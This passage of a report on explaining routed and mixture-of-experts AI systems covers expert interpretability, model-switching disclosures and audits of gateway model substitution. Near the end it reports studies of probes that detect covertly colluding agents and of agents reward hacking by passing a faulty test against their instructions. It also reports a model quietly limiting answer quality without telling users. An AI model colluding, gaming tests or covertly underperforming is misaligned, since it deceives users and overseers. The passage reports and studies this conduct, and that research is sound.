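In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) got a more hopeful result by studying neurons. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or kinds of code, and let each probe use only a few neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often enough for near-perfect detection, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. Neurons were also less mixed in meaning where routing was sparser. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts at a time, did better than Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8. Size doesn't seem to explain the advantage over dense models, since OLMoE, with about one billion parameters active per token, did better than a dense model from the same family with seven billion. But part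 of the gap may come from the search, which kept the best result for each concept from any expert in any layer and so gave the mixture-of-experts models far more candidates.

They then had a language model write a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, based on the 20 passages where the expert's weighted output was largest. Most labels described something much narrower than a subject. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another responds to the provinces and counties of Iran. However, one expert in an early layer of OLMoE is something like a legal expert. It works mostly on legal and patent documents and favors words such as "patents" and "inventor".

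A second language model tested each label by using it to tell passages where the expert was active from passages where it wasn't. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that are detected), and a perfect score is 1.

Lasy and colleagues think that experts have no single job that a label could describe. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. For every expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert had one subject, its features should all fall into one group, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 16.6. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b,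 an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE, so they were somewhat related but covered much more than one subject. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs". Lasy and colleagues suggest that such pairings are efficient, because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering.

Their method, RouterInterp, describes an expert by up to 45 of these features, which a language model merges into a paragraph. On gpt-oss-20b the descriptions had an F1 score of 0.49, against 0.30 for a list of the tokens that most often reach the expert. On OLMoE the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. That is a real improvement, but precision on gpt-oss-20b was only 0.47 in the version for which they report it, so predictions that an expert would be active were wrong more often than right.

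### Conflicting results and different measurements

Lasy and colleagues also tried the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, which scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, far below 0.8. Much of the gap comes from differences between the two tests. Herbst and colleagues used ten active and ten inactive passages per expert, so predicting "active" every time would score 0.67. In Lasy and colleagues' test, only 15 percent of the passages were active, so the same approach would score 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also took their active passages from the moments when the expert's output was strongest, while Lasy and colleagues counted any passage with a token that the router sent to the expert.

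Both results can therefore be right. "Closes brackets in LaTeX" may describe what an expert does when it has the most influence and leave out most of its ordinary work. The stricter test is more relevant for explaining a particular answer, since most tokens in an answer won't be ones where any expert's influence peaks. The claim about neurons is separate, because an expert could process text about herbs and C++ with different neurons, each with a clear meaning, even though the router sends it both.

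Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a reason why labels are so hard to find. The router only multiplies, so for two tokens a and b the difference in scores is

$$W h_a - W h_b = W(h_a - h_b)$$

Tokens with nearly the same hidden state get nearly the same scores, so they tend to go to the same experts. Very different hidden states can also lead to the same experts. On this account, experts divide up whatever the hidden states encode, which can include the subject, the style, the position in a sentence or the words likely to come next. Labelling the experts is then at least as hard as understanding hidden states in general, which nobody can yet do.

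Their experiments fit this. They compared the experts used by solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition math problems. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60 percent of their most-used experts, which was no more than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon went to the same experts while the model was processing the text, and the routing diverged only once the model began to answer. An auditor who recorded only how the model routed the question would miss this difference.

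Mixture-of-experts models rely on largely different neurons for different domains, but those neurons are not grouped into one expert per domain. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the most important neurons for two samples overlapped by 58 to 74 percent when the samples came from the same domain, compared with 15 to 24 percent when they came from different domains. Most of the neurons specific to one domain were in a minority of experts, and those experts also served other domains. This explains how some researchers could find that routing favored certain experts for a domain such as medicine, while others found no medical expert.

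Ye and colleagues look instead at a token's path, which is its top expert in each of several successive layers. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same path through nine middle layers had a common meaning, even across languages. For example, "overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words for it. A colon took different paths in a clock time, before a list and in computer code. Paths are probably better to label than single experts, but there are far more of them, and a path's label still only describes which tokens take it.

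### Switching experts off

Suppose the document reader's trace in the loan case shows which experts handled the digits on the misread payslip. To find out whether one of those experts caused the error, an investigator has to change something and see whether the reading changes.

The effect of removing an expert depends on how the investigator removes it. In the four-expert example, setting the output of expert 3 to zero reduces the total from 2.34 to 0.73, so expert 3 looks decisive. Barring the router from choosing expert 3 makes it choose expert 2 instead, with weights of 0.82 for expert 1 and 0.18 for expert 2. If expert 2 gives an output of 8, the total is 2.28, almost the same as the original, just as removing one voter from a unanimous vote may not change the result.

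Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, used the first method to test whether an expert's activity predicts its influence. They ranked experts by four common statistics, including how often the router picks an expert and how much weight it gets on average. At 200 positions in a text, they removed the highest-ranked active expert, then the lowest-ranked one, and compared how much each removal harmed the model's prediction of the next token. They did this for five layers in each of three models. None of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model reliably identified the expert that mattered more.

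Redundancy is a large part of the reason. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that were tested, removing seven of a layer's eight active experts lowered the probability of the correct next token by about 8 percent or less on average. In the last layer, the probability fell by 35 percent. The weight an expert received for a token predicted the expert's influence only in that last layer, and only weakly. So for most layers, the fact that an expert was active is poor evidence that it made the difference.

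A group of experts might matter even if no single expert in it does. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested this on Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. The researchers used the routing to pick 16 experts each for mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and registered their predictions before switching any experts off. A group counted as a module if removing it hurt performance on its own subject more than removing 16 random experts did, and hurt performance on each related subject at most a third as much. Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Without it, the model's perplexity on Arabic text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 8.2 to 49.

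The other results depended on the measurement. Under a looser statistical rule, mathematics and Spanish passed too, Spanish by a margin of 0.002, while code failed by 0.009. Removing the code group made program text harder to predict but didn't change the score on 60 programming problems. The test may also have been too blunt, because Salomone and colleagues appear to have switched off experts with the same numbers in every layer, although expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in the next.

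Findings conflict more sharply over the experts that serve every subject. In Command A+, switching off up to 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered the score on a general-knowledge exam by only about 11 percentage points. When Wang, Xu and colleagues switched off the standing committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, correct answers fell from 39 percent to 12, 9 or 3 percent, depending on the layer. The two tests used different models and chose the experts differently. Wang, Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare the committee with randomly chosen experts, so removing any few experts from those layers might have caused some of the damage. The share of questions with no answer also rose from 3 percent to more than a third. Random guessing among four options would get 25 percent right, so the model had probably lost the ability to answer in the expected form,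 whether or not it also lost knowledge.

The experiment in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) comes closest to explaining a single answer. It takes questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others, and uses the difference to identify experts that may hold the relevant fact. Switching these experts off disrupted the answer significantly more often than switching off random ones, though far from always. The method worked much less well for facts that the model got right in more than 80 percent of the languages, possibly because the model stores such facts in several places.

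### Forcing a different route

Athmaram and colleagues changed the routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B without removing anything. They raised the score of one chosen expert per layer so that tokens followed a path typical of another kind of text. When they sent a colon in Python code along the path for clock times, the model wrote strings of digits instead of a data type. Digits rose from 9 to 79 percent of the characters, compared with 2 percent when they chose the experts at random.

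Subjects were harder to change. Forcing the path for religion raised the probability of religious words about sevenfold, but only from 0.12 percent under a random path to 0.83 percent, and the text stayed much the same. Digits may have been easier because they lead to more digits. Forcing the path for only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60 percent.

Law was one of the nine subjects tested, and the effect was weak. Compared with a random path, the law path raised the odds of legal words by about 70 percent but roughly doubled the odds of religious ones. An investigator who saw tokens on that path and reported that the model was "thinking about law" would have little evidence for the claim.

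These experiments show that routing can change the output, but the intervention was stronger than anything in normal use. It gave the chosen expert about 96 percent of the weight in its layer, while a top expert normally gets about 42 percent. When the religion experts were forced on at the normal weight, they still raised the probability of religious words to about 3.5 times the unforced level.

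### Models designed for readable experts

Some researchers try to make experts easier to label from the start. In *EMO* (2026), the router picks a pool of experts for each document, and all the document's tokens must stay within it. Since a document usually stays on one subject, groups of experts can specialise by subject without anyone labelling the training data. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shares one router among neighbouring layers, so that tokens follow fewer and more regular paths. Some paths mainly carry punctuation, others names or verbs of speech. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), the router favours experts whose activations are easier to interpret. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found cleaner representations in mixture-of-experts models than in dense networks with a similar error rate, but only in toy models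 with artificial data.

A router can also be made easier to interpret with little effect on perplexity. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) give each expert an anchor, a learned point in the same space as the hidden states, and score experts by how closely the direction of a token's hidden state matches the anchor's. Under one training schedule, perplexity was about 1 percent worse than with an ordinary router (12.57 against 12.45). Under another, it was slightly better (12.52 against 12.57). The experts were, however, no more specialised than with an ordinary router. An investigator can see which anchor a token was closest to, but still has to work out what the expert did with the token.

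*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a later design whose experts are simple enough to interpret. Each of the 1,024 experts in a layer responds to one direction in the hidden state and adds one direction to it. An investigator can translate the added direction into the words it makes more likely. Ternovtsii and Bilak judged only about 15 percent of the experts to have one clear topic, and 65 percent to be moderately mixed. Blocking one geographic expert cut the probability of place names by 23 percent on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But for two of the four categories they tested, blocking the labelled expert changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected it.

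This model does have an expert for law, whose output favors "court" and "case". Steering tokens toward it raised the probability of legal words by 19 percent. But the model has only about 80 million parameters, and its perplexity was 33.9, worse than the 32.8 of a version with an ordinary router. Scaling up the approach could also be inefficient. Lasy and colleagues point out that earlier designs with very large numbers of experts, which also made routing easier to read, used more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computing power.

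## When a router picks the model, can anyone tell which one answered?

The model a router chooses writes the entire answer, unlike an expert inside a mixture-of-experts model. An investigator who knows which model answered can examine it separately, but often only the company that runs the router knows which model that was.

### How routers choose

The simplest router is a fixed, hand-written rule. ChatGPT, for example, chooses a model partly by the user's plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, from October 2026 GPT-6 Sol answers most chats on the Plus and Pro plans, while Free users get GPT-6 Luna.

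Other routers are classifiers, small models that learn from examples where to send each request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that screen requests to Claude Fable 5 for risky biology. Flagged requests go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. To explain a routing decision like this, an investigator has to explain the output of another model, the classifier.

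A language model can also act as the router. A developer might instruct it to "send documents that are hard to read to the large reader", and it replies with the name of the model to use. It can also give a reason, but like the refusal letter in the loan case, that reason may have little to do with how the choice was made.

In a cascade, the route depends on the cheap model's answer as well as on the question, so the cascade doesn't escalate a confident mistake to another model. If the cheap document reader misreads 2,900 euros as 2,400 with 95 percent confidence, a cascade that escalates below 90 percent will accept the wrong figure.

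Some routes depend on things outside the request altogether. Mohammed, writing for Beebom Gadgets, reports that Google's Gemini app switches models when demand for its Pro model is very high. In July 2026, ChatGPT users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.5 Instant got GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which they could not select from the menu. The routing formula therefore needs a second input, s, for the user's plan, past usage and the load on the servers:

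$$F(x, s) = f_{r(x,s)}(x)$$

The same question can get a different model an hour later, and nothing in the question explains why.

### Two explanations for one decision

Explaining a routed decision means explaining both why the router chose that model and why the model gave that answer. Suppose the document router in the loan case sends files of up to three pages to the cheaper reader and longer files to the better one. The applicant uploads three pages of payslips and is refused. If the file had included a blank fourth page, it would have gone to the better reader and the applicant would have got the loan.

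| File | Reader | Income read | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages | Cheaper | 2,400 euros | Refuse |
| Three pages and a blank one | Better | 2,900 euros | Approve |
| Three pages and a blank one, with the router overridden | Cheaper | 2,400 euros | Refuse |

The last row shows that the blank page matters only because it changes the route. Write x for the original file, x′ for the file with the blank page, and a and b for the cheaper and the better reader. The change in the income figure has two parts:

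$$f_b(x') - f_a(x) = \underbrace{[f_b(x') - f_a(x')]}_{\text{change of route}} + \underbrace{[f_a(x') - f_a(x)]}_{\text{change of file}}$$

Here the first part is 500 euros and the second is zero. (In other cases the split can depend on whether the investigator changes the route or the file first.)

An explanation of the cheaper reader alone would give the blank page no importance, which is correct for that reader but wrong for the whole system. A truthful counterfactual explanation of the system could be that the applicant would have received credit if they had added a blank page. That would be an absurd reason for refusing credit, but it would help an auditor by showing that the two readers disagree about the same payslips. Someone has to run the reader that the router did not choose to discover this, and the applicant can't.

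### ChatGPT's router, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which its *Model Release Notes* described as "a single auto-switching system". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess". Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users assumed GPT-5 was one model. After complaints about lost models and uneven answers, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

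Even specialists could only guess at how the router worked. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that the system might send parts of one query to different models, but he couldn't confirm it. William Falcon, who heads the company Lightning AI, noted that outsiders didn't know whether GPT-4 had used a router too. OpenAI then let users see which model had answered by hovering over the "Regenerate" button, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

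On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a safety measure that would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the system in a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that it covered "sensitive and emotional topics", switched models message by message, and returned to the default afterwards, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder reported that users were not notified of a switch, and heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger one.

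Telling users which model is answering only when they ask is a weak safeguard if the router can choose a different model for each message. "Which model are you?" is not a sensitive question, so the router might send it to the default model, which would correctly give its own name. The user would still not know which model had answered the earlier message about their distress.

In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to handle such conversations as well as the reasoning model did. It began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead if the user had chosen automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. On December 11, it removed automatic switching to reasoning models for users on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. Those users would now get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking" themselves.

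OpenAI said the rollback was meant "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, gives other likely reasons. A source said that slow reasoning answers had reduced the number of daily users. Reasoning also costs more, and Altman had said that the router raised the share of free users who used it from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent. The rollback also ended the rerouting of distressed messages for the hundreds of millions of people it affected. OpenAI justified this by citing the new model's better safety scores.

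Paying users kept the router, and from March 2026 they could turn it on or off in a configuration menu. By late 2026, the Instant setting on their plans switched models only for safety reasons.

### What other companies disclose

Anthropic went through a similar dispute in June 2026. Fable 5 openly redirected risky cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model. But for requests about building frontier language models, it limited the quality of its own answers in a way that was "not visible to the user". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that such requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that developers using its programming interface (API) would receive a reason.

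Users now see a notice when Claude switches models, and a label names the model that answered, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Constellation Research. It can still be hard to tell why Claude switched. The checks that trigger a switch also cover files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can cause one, according to an Anthropic help page. With Opus 5 and 5.5, users can turn switching off, and a flagged message then pauses the conversation (see Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*).

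In November 2025, Google also began sending the hardest questions in its search engine's AI Mode to Gemini 3 Pro, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025). Some products, such as GitHub's Copilot, label each answer with the model that produced it, but fewer explain why the router chose that model.

### When the label may be wrong

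Many businesses buy access to models through a gateway, a service that offers models from many companies through one connection, rather than from the company that made the model. The gateway labels the text it returns with the name of the model the customer ordered, but it may have used a cheaper one, by mistake or to save money. The loan vendor might rent its document reader this way and unknowingly give the lender the wrong model name.

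It isn't clear how common this is. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46 percent of the endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to) failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But honest services can fail such checks too, so 46 percent is not an estimate of fraud.

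Zhang and colleagues' own audit, IRIS, needs only the returned text. It asks for random digits or strings because language models are bad at randomness and each deviates from it in different ways, such as favoring certain digits or avoiding repeats. The auditor first collects answers from a trusted source of the advertised model and from likely substitutes. A program turns each answer into 179 measurements, and a classifier learns to estimate which model wrote the answer. An answer that looks sufficiently unlike the advertised model's counts as a "tell".

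Honest endpoints produce some tells by chance. Let a be the rate of tells from the advertised model, q the rate from the substitute, and ε the share of requests that go to the substitute. The overall rate is

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,q$$

Suppose a is 2 percent and q is 60 percent, and the auditor collects 80 answers.

| Share of answers replaced | Expected tells in 80 answers |
|---|---|
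| None | 1.6 |
| 1 percent | 2.1 |
| 10 percent | 6.2 |
| All | 48 |

Complete replacement is obvious, but replacing 1 percent adds only half a tell on average. An endpoint that replaces nothing would produce three or more tells by chance in about a fifth of such audits. If the auditor observes tells at a rate of 8 percent, the estimated replacement rate is ε = (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or about 10 percent.

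More queries help, but small shares need many. In the best case, the advertised model almost never produces a tell, so a single one is strong evidence. To catch the substitute with probability 1 − δ, the auditor then needs about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\,q}$$

queries. For a 95 percent chance with q at 60 percent, that means 5 queries if the gateway replaces everything, 50 if it replaces a tenth and 500 if it replaces a hundredth. When the two models write similar answers, the number grows with 1/ε² instead, so a share ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many queries.

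### What the audits can detect

Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 models available through the gateway OpenRouter. They built the diluted streams themselves by mixing real answers from two models. When 30 percent of the answers were replaced, IRIS detected the substitution 85 percent of the time on average using 80 queries, and it raised false alarms on 1.7 percent of honest streams. The detection figure excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of advertised model and substitute, in which the two models were closely related or the advertised one had no distinctive habits. Detection fell only to 78 percent when the substitute was missing from the auditor's library.

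They also compared services that all offered the same open model, and could tell the services apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in low-level code and in quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. So outputs can differ statistically even when the model is the same, and the provider may not intend the difference. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on its "Extended" setting and corrected this in early February, and the model's name stayed the same throughout.

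Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed an audit around this problem in *API-TAIL*. Legitimate changes to a model's settings tend to shift all the answers together. For instance, a higher temperature makes word choice more random, so every answer becomes somewhat more surprising. Occasionally substituting another model leaves most answers unchanged but produces a few very odd ones.

API-TAIL sends ordinary requests and runs its own copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each returned answer is. A token's surprisal is −log of the probability that the model gave it, so unlikely tokens score high. For each answer, the audit computes

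$$z = \frac{\text{total surprisal} - \text{expected surprisal}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the model's own answers would average 25 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer totaling 43 gets a z-score of 3.6. The audit first finds the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero, which removes the shift they share. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit on that count, Mei and colleagues simulated honest services with 16 to 19 different settings and took the strictest limit that all of them would usually pass. In their main tests, the limit was between five and eight such answers out of 200.

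On 26 real endpoints classed as honest, the audit's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. With 10 percent of answers replaced and 200 requests, the audit detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long answers, the audit almost never detected it, even with 25 percent of answers replaced and 400 requests.

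The false alarm rate depends on whether the auditor accounts for the settings an honest provider might use. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repetition, one version of the audit flagged the model developer's own service 27 percent of the time. They also tested a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. The audit flagged it in 79 percent of cases with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. An auditor who treated those flags as proof of substitution might accuse the company falsely.

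For comparison, IRIS also needs a trusted source of the advertised model, and API-TAIL needs a copy of the model itself, so API-TAIL can't be used on closed models such as GPT-6. Both methods estimate how an endpoint behaves over many requests, so neither can establish which model processed one applicant's payslips last March. To establish that, someone would have had to record the route at the time.

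### Is routing the easiest combination to explain?

A routed decision is arguably easy to explain, provided the operator discloses the route. Only one model produced the answer, so there are no votes to reconcile, and any method that explains that model on its own also explains what it did here. The investigator can also override the router and rerun the case, as in the loan table. If the router follows a fixed rule, such as "files of up to three pages go to the cheaper reader", that rule fully explains why this model was chosen.

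The argument is weaker when the router is a trained model, because the router and the chosen model then both need explaining. If the chosen model is a large language model, no current method explains it fully. A label naming the model doesn't explain why the router chose it, and a notice that a safety check fired doesn't identify the words that triggered it. A sufficient reason for the decision must also cover the router's choice of model. For the three-page file, fixing everything printed on the payslips doesn't guarantee a refusal, because a change to another page could still make the router send the file to the other reader.

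Even so, disclosure would help a lot in the loan case if it reached the applicant, who sees only the lender's letter and not the vendor's label in the lender's files. If the letter also said "our cheaper document reader found an income of 2,400 euros", the applicant could check that figure against the payslips and would have a reason to ask for a second reading.

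## Do findings about a single model still hold inside a larger system?

When a router sends a file to one model, an explanation of that model covers most of the decision. But researchers usually study a model on its own, with inputs they chose. An investigator who relies on their findings assumes they also hold for the copy running inside the lender's system.

### Models and systems

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that this research explains models rather than the systems people deal with, writing that "Though models may think, only systems behave". In their terms, a language model takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next token, and a system is the software that contains the model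 and uses those probabilities.

This gap exists even in the simplest chatbot, because separate software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model deciding on a loan gives "approve" a probability of 0.55 and "refuse" 0.45. If the software always takes the most likely token, it approves every such applicant, but if it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it refuses 45 percent of them. A complete explanation of the network accounts for the two probabilities, but explaining the refusals also requires knowing how the software picks tokens.

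Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect explanations of individual models to be insufficient when a system combines models in complicated ways, as ensembles and multi-agent systems do. They compare multi-agent systems to a flock of birds or a marketplace, which are hard to understand by studying one bird or one trader. They add that a feature inside a model may only be a pointer to something that happens elsewhere. In the loan case, an investigator might find a feature for "low income" in the agent that drafts the letter, but the feature would only reflect a figure that the document reader got wrong.

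Their argument is philosophical and comes without experiments. They don't claim that nobody can explain systems, and they see room for a new field that would try. One could also object that a combined system consists of models and ordinary code, so anyone who understood all the models and the code would understand the system. That is true in principle, but it requires findings about each model to carry over to the system. They should do so if three conditions hold:

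- **Same weights:** the system runs the model that the researchers studied, not an altered copy.
- **Similar inputs:** the model receives the kind of input that the researchers gave it.
- **A property of one component:** what the investigator wants to explain lies inside one model and not in how several interact.

### Altered weights

Companies often alter a model before they put it into a product. They may prune it (delete some of its weights), fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or merge it with another model (combine the weights of both).

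Researchers have tested whether sparse autoencoders still work after pruning. An autoencoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of features z and then tries to rebuild h from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_E h + b_E), \qquad \hat{h} = W_D z + b_D$$

The W's and b's are learned numbers, and σ is a function that sets most features to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

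The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. To test an old autoencoder on an altered model, researchers feed the altered model's hidden states to the autoencoder and measure the share of variance it leaves unexplained. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the autoencoder does no better than guessing the average hidden state every time.

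Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. At layer 12 of the pruned model, the sparse autoencoder trained on the original model still explained 86.7 percent of the variance in the main stream of hidden states, compared with 88.3 percent for a new one they trained on the pruned model. The gap was wider for the attention outputs in the same layer, at 80.2 against 85.9 percent.

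The method of pruning also matters. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. Wanda, the method that Gupte and colleagues used, first multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the signal it receives. A weight of 0.1 on a signal of 20 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 on a signal of 1 scores only 0.5, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports how much variance the original autoencoders left unexplained under each method:

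| Model | Not pruned | Wanda, 30% deleted | Magnitude, 30% deleted | Magnitude, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.7% | 28.3% | 36.9% | 53.3% |

After Wanda pruning removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the model's autoencoder still left only 2.4 percent of the variance unexplained. Magnitude pruning at that level reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5, which means that many features an investigator might look for no longer appeared. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B left a quarter of the variance unexplained even before pruning.

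Features may have changed meaning even when the reconstruction is good. Gupte and colleagues tested this indirectly by using the features to change one fact about something while leaving other facts alone. The original autoencoder scored higher than the retrained one on the birth countries of Nobel laureates (0.79 versus 0.63), but lower on the countries that cities are in (0.58 versus 0.64). Neither was clearly better, which is encouraging for anyone who has only the original.

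Both studies are about pruning, and their figures may not apply to fine-tuned or merged models. Merging can produce behavior that neither parent has. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by two weights in sequence. Model A has the weights 1 and 4, and model B has 4 and 1, so both turn x into 4x. Averaging the weights gives 2.5 and 2.5, so the merged model turns x into 6.25x. An ensemble that averaged the two outputs would still give 4x. Even someone who understood both parents perfectly would have to examine the merged model.

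There is some evidence that a probe can still work after the model it was trained on is fine-tuned. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) study probes that detect whether AI agents on a committee are secretly working together. They fine-tuned a copy of the open model Qwen3-14B on the replies of colluding agents, so that it pushed for the wrong option without being instructed to. A probe trained on the original model ranked agents running this copy above honestly fine-tuned ones with an AUROC of 0.995. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluder scores higher than a randomly chosen honest agent, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

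The threshold for raising an alarm carried over less well. Mohsin and Rahman had set it so that the alarm would go off in 1 percent of discussions without collusion. In the new test, the alarm went off in 21 percent of discussions with honestly fine-tuned agents and 28 percent of those where every agent ran the original model. Since the rate was no lower with the original model, the changed weights were probably not the main problem. The new discussions simply differed from the ones Mohsin and Rahman had used to set the threshold.

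### Unfamiliar inputs

In a combined system, a model's inputs often come from other components and may be quite different from the text researchers used to study it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tested several standard methods on a model browsing live websites.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had tasks such as finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site. At each step, it received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. In about a third of 2,071 steps, it made up an action instead, often trying to use a search box that wasn't on the list.

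A probe predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model wrote its first token. Aghzal and colleagues then tried steering, which pushes the hidden state along the direction a probe has learned. Steering with a probe from slightly later, when the model began to name the page element, corrected 85 percent of the errors but turned 7 percent of the valid actions into errors. If those rates held for all 2,071 steps, made-up actions would fall from about 675 to about 200.

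However, the effect depended on how the list of actions was formatted. The original list was in JSON, a data format for software. When Aghzal and colleagues used a numbered list instead, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The probe had apparently learned something about the format as well as the error. Format also affected which neurons mattered in the mixture-of-experts models that Zhou and colleagues studied. In the loan case, a finding about the letter agents could stop being true if the vendor changed the layout in which its document reader reports an income, even though nobody had changed the agents.

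Other methods explained less. The best attempt to adjust selected parts of the network fixed only 8.9 percent of the errors. Aghzal and colleagues also tried an autoencoder trained on ordinary text, but the features that best separated errors from valid actions mostly had no visible connection to the problem. Such an autoencoder may lack features for things that come up only when a model acts, like tracking a goal.

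It was also hard to tell which part of the input the model relied on. Scrambling the list of actions often changed the model's choice. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element earlier, so it could recover it from its own history. The researchers also tried to create matching failures by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen. The agent then made up an action only 38 percent of the time, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

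These results come from one small model and one kind of error, so a larger model might give clearer results. Still, anyone relying on a probe in a new system can at least change the layout of the inputs and check whether the probe still works.

Mohsin and Rahman ran a similar check across two tasks. A probe trained on committee votes had an AUROC of 0.994 on code reviews, and one trained on code reviews had an AUROC of 0.966 on committee votes. The thresholds again shifted, giving false alarm rates of 2.5 and 4.0 percent instead of 1 percent. Resetting the threshold requires only examples of honest behavior from the new task, which are much easier to collect than examples of collusion.

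### What a group does that one agent doesn't

In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) warn that ethical tests of isolated models may not predict how groups of them behave. One of their examples is groupthink, in which agents suppress their doubts to fit in with the others. They propose measuring individual agents, the interactions between them and the whole system, and tracing how information from one agent affects the internal states of another. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments.

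Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides behavioural evidence. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the code tests was faulty. Agents cheated if they wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. They could instead submit correct code that failed it, or report the fault. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33 percent cheated in the first round when they worked in teams of 4 or 16.

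Most of this difference probably didn't come from working in a group. The agents in a team shared a file listing their teammates' earlier work, but in the first round it was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When 68 agents working alone were given the same sentence, 30 cheated. The first-round result therefore came from the agents' inputs, and anyone could have found it by testing a single agent with that sentence in its instructions.

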